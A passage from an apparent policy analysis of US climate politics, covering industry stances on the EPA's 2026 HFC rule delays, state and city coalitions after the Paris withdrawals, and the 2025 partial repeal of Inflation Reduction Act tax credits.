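Chemours was much less worried. A spokesperson said that the transition was already well advanced, especially in homes and small commercial buildings, and that the rule would not change underlying demand. AHRI's president, Stephen Yurek, said that nearly 90% of air conditioners for these buildings use substitute refrigerants (Daly, 2026, *Trump reverses grocery, air conditioning pollution regulations because they're too woke*). Chemours is therefore closer to the solvent firm whose substitute sells equally well without the ban.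 It may also profit from the delay, because companies that made HFCs in the past hold many of the allowances, and scarcer HFCs fetch higher prices. But Solstice, Honeywell's refrigerant spin-off, has a similar history, and it objected and asked the EPA for shorter extensions.

Chemours did lobby on a matter that affected its own market. The 2023 rule let companies import unlimited numbers of outdoor air-conditioning units filled with older refrigerants, and contractors use these units to repair broken systems. Chemours and AHRI petitioned the EPA to close this loophole. The agency had not responded when it proposed the delays, according to *EPA Undermines the HFC Phasedown*, an analysis by the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council.

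The wholesalers' association, Heating, Air-conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International (HARDI), defends the phase-down in general but opposes the parts that cost its members money. It supported the AIM Act, then sued the EPA in 2021 over the first rule under it, which it thought too strict. The appeals court struck down that rule's tracking system, which was meant to catch smuggled refrigerant. In June 2026 HARDI sued again, this time because it thought the new delays for food shops and warehouses were too generous. It welcomed the part of the same rule that let its members sell their remaining stock of older air conditioners.

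Companies other than grocers also gained. ALTA Refrigeration, a Georgia company that builds cooling systems for warehouses, wanted looser limits, and Vice President JD Vance visited it in August 2025. NRDC says that a "splinter group" won the warehouse delay by lobbying Vance and Zeldin, although most American cold storage warehouses already use ammonia, which does not warm the climate. *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reports that ALTA has since sued the EPA for not loosening the rules enough.

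### Taking the EPA to court

HARDI and two contractors' associations filed their challenge on 24 June 2026, and AHRI and the Alliance followed a day later. NRDC, 18 states, the District of Columbia and New York City sued in July, putting environmentalists on the same side as manufacturers in court, which is rare for a climate rule.

The rule also has defenders. The Climate Litigation Database's *Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. EPA* shows that ALTA and a trade association asked to help the EPA defend it, even while challenging its treatment of warehouses. Four associations whose members depend on refrigeration asked to help as well. Policy feedback may strengthen this side over time. A supermarket that installs a system using older refrigerant in 2028 will need more of it whenever the system leaks, perhaps for many years. Unlike a supermarket with carbon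 dioxide equipment, it will then have a reason to lobby against the deeper supply cuts of 2029 and 2036.

Even if the manufacturers win, the ruling may come too late for them to recover much of their money. The rule took effect on 27 July 2026, and in August AHRI and the Alliance asked the court to speed up the case, citing "nonrecoverable" costs. *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* (Cheuk, 2026) reports that, under their timetable, the court would hear arguments by December and could rule in 2027 at the earliest. Shops can keep ordering the older equipment in the meantime.

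Manufacturers had more success in a case that threatened the AIM Act itself. RMS of Georgia, a small company that trades as Choice Refrigerants, said that the EPA's allowances had given more than 20% of its market share to others. It argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its power to make law by giving the agency so much freedom to choose who gets allowances. The appeals court rejected this argument in August 2025. The company then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (No. 25-1079), and 21 states supported it, as Kurt (2026) reports in *21 States, Other Prominent Parties, File SCOTUS Briefs in 'Choice Refrigerants' Case*.

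A win for the company could have ended the phase-down. The appeals court had said that the rules for sharing out allowances could not be separated from the cap on supply, so both would probably have been struck down. AHRI and the Alliance opposed the company as parties to the case. HARDI and the contractors' association, PHCC, filed a supporting brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae*. They warned that companies would lose much of the billions of dollars they had invested, that older products would flood in from abroad, and that the United States would probably break its treaty obligations and face trade restrictions.

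Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The brief cites a rise in the industry's capital spending from $760 million in 2017 to $1.25 billion in 2021, but spending had already passed $1 billion in 2019, more than a year before the Act became law. Companies may have been preparing for the Kigali Amendment or state laws, or expanding for other reasons.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 22 June 2026, two days before HARDI and the contractors sued the agency whose programme they had just been defending. These groups clearly defended the AIM Act, since they paid lawyers to protect it, but the challenge might well have failed without them. The Supreme Court turns down most petitions, and no judge on the appeals court had asked for a vote on rehearing the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. EPA*.

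### Will the phase-down last?

In April 2026, before the final rule, Rabe argued that American backtracking would probably hurt the HFC regime but not destroy it. Congress had not formally tried to repeal the AIM Act, although it had reversed many climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act. A resolution to overturn some of the EPA's HFC rules had failed. Rabe also pointed to continued industry support, the fear of losing export markets, and states ready to act if the federal government did not.

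American exporters have growing markets abroad for the new equipment whatever the EPA does. The European Union cut its HFCs by more than 40% between 2015 and 2023. By 2020 more than 26,000 European supermarkets had moved away from them, compared with about 600 in the United States. The American figure has since grown to more than 2,800 food stores, by NRDC's count. If American shops are slow to buy the new equipment, exporters may lose some of their foreign markets to European and Canadian competitors.

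Most of what has happened since April supports Rabe's forecast. The final rule delayed deadlines with set dates by at most six years, while Rabe had thought delays of up to a decade possible. The United States is still a party to the Kigali Amendment, the AIM Act is still in force, and its schedule for cutting supply has not changed. Enforcement is less certain. Rabe reports that the EPA has cut back its work at the border, but Leopold and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, say the agency still actively enforces the phase-down.

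The losses go beyond the equipment deadlines. In May 2026 the EPA proposed to exempt refrigerated trucks and shipping containers from rules on repairing leaks, and it plans to reconsider the leak rules more broadly. The agency calls the exemption a technical correction, because it had not meant the existing rule to cover this equipment. American manufacturers may also lose some customers abroad because the US has halted its payments to the Multilateral Fund.

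States could make up for some of this. The AIM Act barred new state rules on certain HFC uses until January 2026. Washington state already inspects for leaks and fines shops that sell prohibited refrigerants, and in 2025 it passed a law to expand the recovery and reuse of HFCs. California and New York help pay for cleaner equipment. Most of these programmes began before January, and it is too early to know how many states will now adopt stricter limits, though the 21 that backed Choice Refrigerants are unlikely to.

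Manufacturers have mixed interests in state action. Strict limits in California would give Hillphoenix more customers, but companies that sell nationwide dislike following different rules in each state. The April 2025 coalition gave this as a reason to keep the federal Act. If more states pass laws, national companies may ask Washington for a single standard, as they did before 2020.

Manufacturers supported US membership of the Kigali Amendment, but there is no public sign that Trump tried to leave and they stopped him. Leaving would also have done little for the grocers, because the AIM Act would still have limited the supply of HFCs. The government could give the grocers what they wanted by changing a regulation, without confronting Congress or risking trade restrictions.

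The wording of the Act made that easier. Congress wrote the supply cuts into the statute but left restrictions on equipment to the EPA's discretion, and the agency loosened those restrictions. Manufacturers were also more united on the Act than on the deadlines. Repeal would have threatened chemical producers, equipment makers and distributors, while the delays hurt some equipment makers badly, left Chemours largely unconcerned and gave distributors something they had asked for. Groups strong enough to keep a country in an agreement can still lose when the government loosens its rules one product at a time.

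The delays may also weaken the industry's support for future limits. Hillphoenix hired early and Lennox bought materials early, while competitors that waited can keep selling their old products until 2032. Fewer companies may invest early next time.

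## What did states, cities and companies preserve after the United States left the Paris Agreement?

The Paris Agreement gave American companies much less to defend than the HFC limits did. It did not ban products or open new markets, and it had been in force for only seven months when Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave. Fourteen governors had petitioned him in May to stay. After the announcement, many states, cities and companies promised to continue climate action without the federal government. They kept climate policies going and helped prepare for the country's return in 2021, but they did not prevent the first withdrawal or the second.

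### The coalitions of 2017

The governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance on the day Trump announced the withdrawal. By mid-July it included 13 states and Puerto Rico, with about 32% of the US population and 38% of the US economy, according to the policy institute EESI. Members promised to cut their emissions by 26–28% from 2005 levels by 2025, the same target Barack Obama had set for the whole country. The Alliance's *Pressing Forward* (2025) records later targets of 50–52% by 2030 and 61–66% by 2035. The targets are collective, so the Alliance can miss one without any single governor breaking a promise.

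A larger group signed an open letter called "We Are Still In". Within days it had the support of nine states, 245 cities and counties, 324 colleges and universities, and 1,709 businesses and investors. They pledged to keep supporting climate action in line with the agreement, a much weaker commitment than a numerical target. Climate Mayors, which had 359 member cities by mid-2017, had existed since 2014, before the Paris Agreement was adopted. A later umbrella group, America Is All In, has more than 5,000 members.

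Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, and Jerry Brown, then governor of California, set up America's Pledge to add up what states, cities and companies were doing. The coalition's share of US emissions grew from 35% to 51% in two years, according to Brookings' *Building an ambitious US climate policy from the bottom up*. By then the states and cities involved had 65% of the population and 68% of the economy. These shares measure the size of the places that made commitments rather than the cuts they promised, so emissions from a power plant in a member state count towards the 51% even if its owner plans to run it for another thirty years.

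### What a coalition could do without Washington

American states regulate much of the electricity supply, and cities set building codes, so some members could back their promises with law. By late 2019, 23 states and the District of Columbia had mandates to reduce emissions, according to WRI's *As Trump Steps Away from Paris Climate Agreement*. Nine northeastern states capped carbon dioxide from their power plants through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. When the first Trump administration tried to loosen national vehicle standards and take away California's right to set its own, four carmakers with 30% of the US market made a deal with California to keep improving fuel economy.

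*Climate Policy Diffusion Across US States* (Das, Linsenmeier and Schwerhoff, 2024) found that when one state adopts a climate policy, other states become more likely to adopt it too. *The politics of decarbonization and the catalytic impact of subnational climate experiments* (Bernstein and Hoffmann, 2018) suggests that local programmes can become hard to reverse as people come to see them as normal, officials and companies learn how to run them, and supporters form alliances. This is the policy feedback described earlier, working through state law.

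The coalition could also reassure other countries that the United States might return. It opened a 27,000-square-foot pavilion at the UN climate talks in Bonn in November 2017 (Leahy 2017, *Half of U.S. Spending Power Behind Paris Climate Agreement*). The federal government held one official event there, at which a Trump adviser defended coal, gas and oil. No other country has followed the United States out of the agreement, but the governors may deserve little of the credit, because other governments had their own reasons to stay, including falling prices for solar panels.

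Reporting to the UN only partly replaced membership. Alliance members promise to report their progress internationally, and the UN keeps a public register of commitments by cities, regions and companies, but only parties to the agreement can submit the national targets it requires. Private donors also could not replace federal money. Bloomberg pledged $15 million to the UN climate body in 2017, when the United States still owed $2 billion of its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries.

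The coalition may have been most useful in preparing for a new president. Joe Biden rejoined the agreement on 19 February 2021 and committed the country to cutting emissions by 50–52% by 2030. Four months before he rejoined, Hultman, Clarke and colleagues published *Fusing subnational with national climate action is central to decarbonization* (2020), which drew on the work of America's Pledge. They modelled a federal programme built on top of state policies and found that it could cut emissions by 49%. Biden's officials could have arrived at a similar target without the study, but its analysis was already available to them.

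This preparation served one party's return to office. Bloomberg, who financed America's Pledge, was running for the Democratic presidential nomination when its 2019 report came out. Bloomberg Philanthropies' press release, *America's Pledge Reveals U.S. Pathways Towards Paris Goals*, said that electing "climate-forward candidates" from 2020 could put the country back on track.

### How much did the coalition reduce emissions?

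The published estimates answer different questions, and people often quote them as if they all measured what the coalition had added.

| Estimate for 2030 | What it assumes | US emissions below 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| NewClimate Institute | National policies stay as they were in 2019, and states, cities and companies keep all their pledges | 25–32% |
| Hultman and colleagues, current measures | Binding federal and state policies continue, and coal plants close as expected | 25% |
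| Hultman and colleagues, expanded state and local action | Leading states do more and many others follow | 37% |
| Hultman and colleagues, with federal action | The federal government adds strong policies of its own | 49% |

The first estimate, from the NewClimate Institute (2019), comes closest to isolating the effect of the pledges. By this estimate, the pledges would cut emissions in 2030 by 540 to 820 million tonnes more than national policies alone. But it assumes that everyone keeps every pledge, including those that no law enforces.

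Hultman and colleagues were stricter about pledges. For example, their current-measures scenario includes the renewable energy standards that bind utilities in 28 states but leaves out the non-binding goals of 142 cities and 24 utilities. It also includes federal rules and the closure of coal plants that were losing money, so the 25% is a forecast for the whole country rather than the coalition's contribution. WRI's *Accelerating America's Pledge* nevertheless described states, cities and companies as "already on pace" to deliver it. Rappler reported at the time that the main causes were market forces and laws in Democratic-led states, notably California and New York.

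Neither study examines which of these laws states would have passed if the United States had stayed in the agreement. Some predate Trump's announcement that it would leave. Hawaii passed its law requiring 100% renewable electricity in 2015, and the northeastern states' cap is older. Others came after the announcement, and WRI counts 138 cities with a commitment to 100% renewable energy in 2019, up from 58 in 2017. Opposition to Trump may have encouraged the later commitments, but so may the falling price of wind and solar power.

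Measured emissions suggest a smaller effect. Between 2005 and 2023, net emissions fell by 24% in the Alliance's states and territories and by 16% in the rest of the country, according to the U.S. Climate Alliance (2025). The national cut was 19%, about three percentage points more than if members had only matched the rest of the country. But 12 of those 18 years came before the Alliance existed, and the states that joined often already had climate policies. Cheap renewable energy also spread without the Alliance. Texas, which is not a member, had more than a quarter of US wind capacity in 2022.

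State policies can also push some emissions elsewhere, which economists call leakage. Resources for the Future's *State Climate Policy Opportunities* modelled rules requiring 80% clean electricity in the Alliance's states by 2030. Emissions would fall by 26 million tonnes a year in those states but rise by 6 million in others, because some clean-energy investment would move to the states with the rules. Polluters in state carbon markets paid $20 to $60 a ton at the end of 2024, but most US emissions are outside these markets, and the national average was $3, according to Resources' *State Carbon Prices Are Here to Stay*.

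The Alliance's own projections show how much its members depended on federal policy. Under the policies in force in January 2025, they were on course to cut emissions from 2005 levels by 39% by 2030 and 48% by 2035. With the Trump administration's planned rollbacks, those cuts shrink to 34% and 39%. The members had promised 50–52% by 2030 and 61–66% by 2035. The Alliance has also modelled further state policies that would bring 2035 emissions 20% below the new projection. The total cut from 2005 levels would then be about 51%, still at least ten points short of the 2035 promise.

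Independent research also suggests that the targets can't be met without federal action. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) found no state that would halve its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. Researchers at the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability think the country could still cut emissions by up to 56% by 2035, but only if state and local governments act ambitiously and the federal government adopts new policies after 2028.

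### The second withdrawal

By January 2025 the coalition was much stronger than it had been in 2017. The Alliance's 24 members made up 60% of the US economy, and it had a permanent staff and years of experience working together. Its leaders had expected the withdrawal. After the November 2024 election they issued a joint statement with Climate Mayors and America Is All In, sent a delegation to the UN talks in Azerbaijan and adopted Biden's new 2035 target as their own.

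Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office anyway. The Alliance wrote to the head of the UN climate body to say its governors would continue the work. The exit took effect on schedule a year later.

The governors had little leverage over Trump. In April 2017, defenders of NAFTA could show him a map of where his own voters would lose sales. Trump also had voters to lose in the five Alliance states he won in 2024 (Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin), but no large group of them would have lost income because the country left the Paris Agreement. A solar developer in Michigan, for example, depends on state energy law and federal tax credits, which apply whether or not the United States is a party to the agreement.

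The same was true of the states themselves. Their climate laws rest on their own authority, so when the United States left the agreement they lost nothing they could sue over or put a price on. They fought harder when they had money at stake. In 2025 their attorneys general worked together and got federal funding restored for climate and clean energy programmes.

Trump then went further than in his first term by also leaving the 1992 climate convention. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that the United States is the first country to do so. The coalition did not prevent this exit either, and it may be harder to undo. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, quotes a warning that a new two-thirds Senate vote would be nearly impossible to win. But the group also thinks the next president could reverse the withdrawal, which fits Nevitt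 and Patel's view that the Senate's 1992 approval still stands.

States cannot join the Paris Agreement in the country's place. The Governor of California's *Weak Trump retreats from Paris Agreement as California leads climate action* (2026) concedes that formally joining requires federal action. California has instead signed memorandums with foreign governments, including Chile, Colombia and Nigeria, and added a partnership with Portugal in November 2026. None of these arrangements commits the United States to anything, but some have had practical results. British Columbia sent specialists to help with the Los Angeles fires of 2025, and California's air regulator advised Australia on its first vehicle emissions standards.

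The UN's annual assessment projects that the world will warm by 2.6°C this century if countries keep their current pledges, 0.3°C more than it estimated a year earlier. *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that the UN blamed the increased odds of greater warming on the United States abandoning its national pledge. The Alliance's targets for 2035 were still in place, but they cover only about 40% of US emissions and bind no national government.

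Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that 120 US mayors, governors, business leaders and others went to the UN talks in Turkey in November 2026, along with about 19 House Democrats. The Democrats had just won control of Congress, which made a US return under the next president seem more likely. Some delegates welcomed the Americans' message. Others said the US retreat had made it easier for their own and other governments to do less, and the European Union, Canada and New Zealand had weakened some of their climate policies.

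### Federal action against state climate laws

State laws could survive both withdrawals because the Paris Agreement was never their legal basis. They are much more vulnerable to pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject. The clearest example is vehicle standards, which California can make stricter than the national ones only because the Clean Air Act lets it ask for permission. Other states can then copy California's standards.

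In 2025 Congress and the Trump administration moved to halt these state programmes. Eleven governors responded by forming the Affordable Clean Cars Coalition to keep promoting cleaner cars and defend their authority over air pollution. The coalition has since grown to 13 states. The Alliance expects the federal rollbacks together to raise its members' 2035 emissions by 15% compared with what they would otherwise have been, with the largest effects in electricity and transport.

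An executive order of April 2025, *Protecting American Energy from State Overreach*, targeted state climate policies more generally. The Alliance's leaders replied that states have independent constitutional authority to act. The order did not itself repeal any state law, but companies deciding whether to build projects that depend on such laws now have to consider whether the laws will last.

Companies also face pressure from Republican-led states. In August 2025, 23 Republican attorneys general wrote to the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets. They demanded information about its members and suggested that companies adopting its targets might be breaking competition or consumer protection law. Sun and Ye (2025), in *Global climate governance remains resilient under Trump 2.0*, call such threats unprecedented.

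Sun and Ye nevertheless find that the share of large US companies with a net-zero pledge had continued to rise by 2025. But pledges are a poor measure of whether companies will defend a climate agreement. A company can keep its target on its website but stop mentioning it elsewhere or cut the budget for meeting it, and a letter from 23 attorneys general gives it a reason to do both. It also loses nothing when the United States leaves Paris, because its pledge was voluntary.

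### Did the agreement create the coalition?

The Paris Agreement had too little time before June 2017 to create defenders through policy feedback. Climate Mayors and many of the coalition members' policies were older than the agreement. But the agreement gave the coalition a common standard. Governors of states with very different energy industries could adopt the national target without negotiating one of their own, and the annual UN talks gave them an audience.

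Trump's withdrawal prompted states, cities and companies to organize. The founders of the U.S. Climate Alliance announced it within hours of his speech, and the name "We Are Still In" was a reply to his decision to leave. But the Alliance was more than a protest, since it kept going through Biden's four years in office, when there was no withdrawal to oppose. Louisiana joined in 2021 and Arizona in 2023.

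Membership has followed party lines more closely over time. Republican governors brought in Massachusetts, Vermont and Maryland in 2017 and 2018. Montana, Virginia, Nevada and Louisiana later left, each after electing a Republican governor, and Virginia returned in April 2026 under a Democrat. Vermont is now the only member with a Republican governor. Sun and Ye describe the membership as stable during Trump's second term. The total has changed little, but whether it stays stable depends on who wins the next elections for governor.

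Governors usually join the Alliance without a vote in the legislature, so their successors can leave just as easily. Two presidents were able to take the country in and out of the Paris Agreement for the same reason. State laws last longer. Nevada left the Alliance in 2023, but its 2019 clean-electricity law remained in force because only the legislature could repeal it.

If the agreement created the coalition, negotiators could hope to repeat the effect by giving states and cities a formal role in future agreements. If opposition to Trump created it, they should expect such a coalition to be largest when it has least influence over the president. On the evidence, both probably contributed, with the agreement supplying the targets and Trump supplying most of the urgency. Such a coalition can keep policies alive until a friendlier president takes office. To stop an unfriendly president from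 leaving the agreement, it would need members whose support that president depends on and who would lose something if the country left.

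## Why did its beneficiaries not save the US clean-energy law?

Many companies stood to lose a great deal of money if Congress repealed the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, whereas almost none stood to lose money when the United States left the Paris Agreement. The Act was the main US means of meeting its Paris target. It created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean power, electric vehicles, efficient homes and the factories that supply them. Bistline, Blanford and colleagues (2023), in *Emissions and Energy Impacts of the Inflation Reduction Act*, compared nine models of its effects. In the models that cover the whole economy, US emissions in 2030 are 33–40% below 2005 levels with the law and 25–31% below without it. The target was a cut of at least 50%, so the law would have closed part of the gap.

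No treaty required Congress to pass this law, but the Paris Agreement lets each country decide how to cut its emissions, so the United States needed domestic laws to keep its promise. The law's designers also tried, on a very large scale, to create domestic groups that would defend it. They wanted companies and workers in Republican districts to depend on the law, so that a Republican government would find repeal too politically damaging. A Republican Congress still repealed much of it in July 2025.

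### Money for Republican districts

Bharat Ramamurti, who helped run Joe Biden's industrial policy, told the Washington Post that the White House had tried to create "the maximum political constituency" for the programme. It tied the credits to jobs and designed them so that much of the investment would go to Republican areas, as Olorunnipa reports in *Biden's climate law boosted red states. Their lawmakers are now gutting it*. Projects in places that had relied on coal, oil or gas earned a bonus.

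By the end of September 2024, companies had announced $421 billion of clean-energy projects that could qualify for the law's credits, and $327 billion of that (78%) was in Republican-held districts, according to *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies?* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025), a University of Oxford policy brief. Other counts cover different projects but show the same pattern. CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?* puts Republican districts' share at 85% of investment and 68% of jobs.

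In December 2024 Biden predicted that undoing these investments would be "politically costly and economically unsound". Mihan and Fankhauser tested a version of that claim in January 2025. They scored Republican representatives on their district's clean-energy investment, their seat's competitiveness and their environmental voting record. They identified 32 who might oppose a large-scale repeal, 14 of whom had already signed an August 2024 letter asking the House Speaker to keep the credits. They rated four of the other 18 as highly likely to oppose repeal and 14 as moderately likely. The Republican majority was three seats at most, so a handful of these representatives could have blocked a repeal.

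The brief warned that party leaders might force even the signatories to vote for repeal, but concluded that a large-scale repeal would be politically difficult. An analyst at the consulting firm Capstone was more confident, telling Semafor in February 2025 that most of the credits would be safe because they benefited Republican districts.

According to the brief's own data, only two of the 25 Republicans whose districts had the most investment had signed the August letter, and 23 of the 25 held seats that forecasters considered solidly Republican. A representative in such a seat has little reason to fear a Democrat, but may fear a primary challenger backed by the president. Much of the investment had gone to places whose representatives could most easily ignore it at a general election.

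### The vote of July 2025

The repeal was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also cut Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and contained $4.5 trillion of tax cuts, according to Spotlight PA (2025). In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to ask the committee drafting the tax provisions to keep the energy credits. Fourteen of them repeated their support for the credits in May. A week later, the House passed its first version of the bill by 215 votes to 214. Thirteen of the 14 voted for it, and the other missed the vote but had meant to support it, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*.

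Another 38 House Republicans had signed a letter demanding full repeal, and only ten of them had projects linked to the law in their districts. Some were budget hardliners who had often voted against their own leaders, so the leaders brought the credits' end dates forward to win them over. The credits' supporters got much less, because nobody believed they would vote the bill down. Buddy Carter of Georgia, for example, had seven projects and 4,462 promised jobs in his district. He had signed the August 2024 letter supporting the credits, but he voted for the bill and praised it as the way to deliver Donald Trump's whole agenda.

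The House passed the final version on 3 July by 218 votes to 214, according to the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives. Two more Republican defections would have defeated it. Of the 32 Republicans on the Oxford list, 31 voted for it. The exception was Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, whose district had no recorded clean-energy investment. He was on the list because of his environmental record, and he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Senate's Medicaid amendments had changed his mind.

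The law did have defenders. Mayors and other local leaders from 39 states asked Congress in a letter to keep the tax credits that state and local governments could use (Mother Jones, *Scores of Local Leaders Urge Congress to Protect Biden's Clean Energy Tax Credits*, 2025). The American Clean Power Association, which represents wind, solar and storage companies, spent $3.8 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, more than six times as much as a year earlier (The Daily Climate, *Renewable energy lobbyists spend millions to fight GOP rollback of climate incentives*).

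But Trump personally opposed the law's green tax credits, writing that he hated them and calling them largely a scam. When Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina raised concerns about Medicaid and energy projects in his state, Trump attacked him publicly, and Tillis announced that he would not run again. Tillis was one of three Republican senators to vote against the bill that cut the credits. Elon Musk, the richest man in the world, threatened to fund challengers to Republicans who supported it, but this had little effect.

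A representative who wanted to save the credits also had to vote against the tax cuts, which made the credits much harder to defend. Separate votes might still not have saved them all. A Senate amendment to keep the credit for home energy improvements failed by 49 votes to 51, according to Senator Shaheen's office. At least two Republicans must have supported it, since Democrats and their allies held only 47 seats.

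### Did voters know where the projects came from?

Republicans might still have rebelled if voters had been likely to punish them for the repeal. To do that, voters would have had to know that a federal law had helped bring the factory or solar farm to their area.

*Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley, 2026) uses three national online surveys from 2024, with 5,026 respondents. It estimates from postcodes how far each respondent lived from new clean-energy projects, then compares people within the same state. About 27% of respondents said they had seen a new project in their community. The 20% who lived nearest to a project were six to seven percentage points more likely to say so than the 20% who lived farthest away.

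Living near a project did not measurably make people more likely to hold Biden responsible for it, though the surveys could not rule out an increase of up to about seven points. In the two surveys that asked about responsibility, 49% of respondents gave their governor substantial credit for clean-energy investment in their state, and 41% gave it to Biden. Even Democrats were slightly more likely to credit their governor (55%) than Biden (53%), according to DeSmith's *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*.

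The researchers also collected public statements about 327 manufacturing projects. Governors had commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Companies most often thanked governors and local officials, perhaps because they expected to deal with both parties for decades. Governors could fairly claim some of the credit, since states had offered land, roads and tax breaks. The question asked about "your state", which may also have led people to think of their governor. But neither the states' contributions nor the question's wording explains why people near a project were no more likely than others to credit Biden.

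In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, Bergquist and Shepherd studied votes as well as opinions. They found no more support for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, in counties that received clean-energy factories under Biden than in similar counties that did not. To find out why, they interviewed people around two battery plants that Ford was building, one of them with the Korean company SK On. The plant in Calhoun County, Michigan, was expected to create 1,700 jobs, or one for every 78 residents. The plant in Hardin County, Kentucky, was expected to create 5,000, or one for every 22.

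Almost everyone interviewed welcomed the jobs, but few thought the plants needed federal support. Local leaders who had worked to attract the plants said that the money was already in place and that ending the incentives would change nothing. But in December 2025 Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric-vehicle batteries and lay off many of the Kentucky workers. Leaders of the construction and electrical unions had understood the plants' link to federal law much better, but one could not persuade his members that Trump would repeal policies that helped them.

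The Michigan plant's opponents organised more easily than its future workers, most of whom had not yet been hired. Neighbours who disliked the plant's appearance or worried about pollution already lived there and could vote. In August 2024, three candidates who campaigned against local officials' support for the plant won their primaries for the township board by wide margins. In Kentucky, opponents had nobody to vote out because the state had bought the site decades earlier and local officials had little say over it.

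### Studies that found an effect on votes

Three more studies of the 2024 election found no general reward for the Democrats, although one found a gain in certain places. Miao, Finnegan and Andersson (2026), in *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth*, compared changes in the vote in counties with and without investment that the law had encouraged. They weighted the counties without investment so that their average characteristics matched those of the counties with it. They found no consistent reward or punishment across the elections for president, Congress and governor. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* estimates that announced investments raised the Democrats' share of the presidential vote by 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.41.

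Center for American Progress Action, a group close to the Democratic Party, did find what it describes as a slight gain in *Industrial Policy Projects Boosted Harris and Hurt Trump in the 2024 Election*. This result differs less from the others than the title suggests. A small gain would fit within the confidence interval of *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward*. The group also counted money from the infrastructure and semiconductor laws, so voters may have been responding to new roads or chip factories.

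Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, also found no general effect, but communities under pressure from both foreign competition and the move away from fossil fuels shifted two to three points towards the Democrats after receiving investment. This is plausible, because a new factory matters most where people expect to lose an existing one. Researchers who divide counties into enough groups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance, but that explanation is less likely here because Pike had a reason for choosing these groups and found the same pattern in detailed data from Michigan.

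All these studies measure whether voters rewarded Democrats for passing the law. But voters could have protected the law in 2025 only if Republicans expected them to punish its repeal. People often react more strongly to losing something than to gaining it, so voters could punish the repeal even if they had not rewarded the law's passage. None of the studies covers an election after the repeal. Still, a voter who does not know that a federal law helped to build a factory is unlikely to blame Congress when the factory closes.

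### Why some credits survived

Companies don't have this problem, since they employ people to follow tax law. Alexander Gazmararian, who co-wrote the survey study, told Heatmap News in March 2026 that companies are much more likely than voters to defend such a law. Several industries kept their credits. The table draws on the Congressional Research Service's two-part analysis, *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

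| Credit | What the 2025 law did | Effect on the federal budget |
|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Ended the credits for vehicles bought after September 2025 | Saves $190 billion by 2034 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency | Ended the credits after 2025 | Saves $99 billion by 2034 |
| New wind and solar power | Required projects to start construction before 5 July 2026 or produce power before 2028 | Saves most of $152 billion by 2033, a total for all new clean power |
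| Clean-energy manufacturing | Ended support for wind parts and critical minerals sooner, and added coal for steelmaking | Saves $49 billion by 2033, about half the cost of the credit |
| New nuclear, geothermal and storage | Kept full credits for projects that start before 2033, with limits on foreign ties | Included in the $152 billion |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept the credit, with limits on foreign ties | None |
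| Carbon capture | Raised the payment for carbon that companies reuse | Costs $11 billion more by 2033 |
| Biofuels | Extended the main credit from 2027 to 2029 | Costs $26 billion more by 2034 |

Party loyalty explains why Republicans were willing to cut a Democratic law, but not why they cut some credits in the table and increased others, since all of them were part of that law.

One possible reason is that lawmakers needed savings to offset some of the bill's tax cuts, and the clean-energy credits had turned out to be expensive. Brookings reports that the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School had raised its estimate of the cost of the law's climate and energy provisions from $385 billion to $1,045 billion over ten years. The credits for electric vehicles, wind and solar offered the largest savings, while ending support for existing nuclear plants would have saved only about $25 billion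 by 2033. But the need for savings does not fully explain the decision, because the bill also spent more on biofuels and carbon capture.

Older industries wanted those two credits. Carbon capture removes carbon dioxide from a factory's or power station's exhaust, and oil companies can pump the gas into ageing fields to force out more oil. The 2022 law paid more for burying the gas permanently. *Assessing the Energy Impacts of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, from the Center on Global Energy Policy, explains that the 2025 law pays the same whether the gas is buried or used to extract oil, at $85 a ton from industrial sources. The lobbyist Frank Maisano told MarketWatch that the link with fossil fuels helped make the credit popular with Republicans, in a report posted by his firm, Bracewell (2025). Biofuels are made largely from crops, and House leaders eased some members' doubts about the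 bill by keeping the biofuel credits in their first draft. The nuclear industry employs more than 70,000 people at existing plants, according to C2ES (2025), a climate policy institute.

The wind and solar industries were long established and well organised, but this was not enough to save the law. They had received federal tax credits long before 2022, and their lobbyists spent heavily. CNN (2025) describes the lobbyists visiting Congress with pins that read "support energy dominance". They argued that wind and solar were already the cheapest sources of power and that utilities could not build them fast enough. This argument supported building solar farms more than subsidising them, since a technology that already beats its competitors on cost needs less help. The Trump administration made a similar point when it called wind and solar mature technologies that distorted the market.

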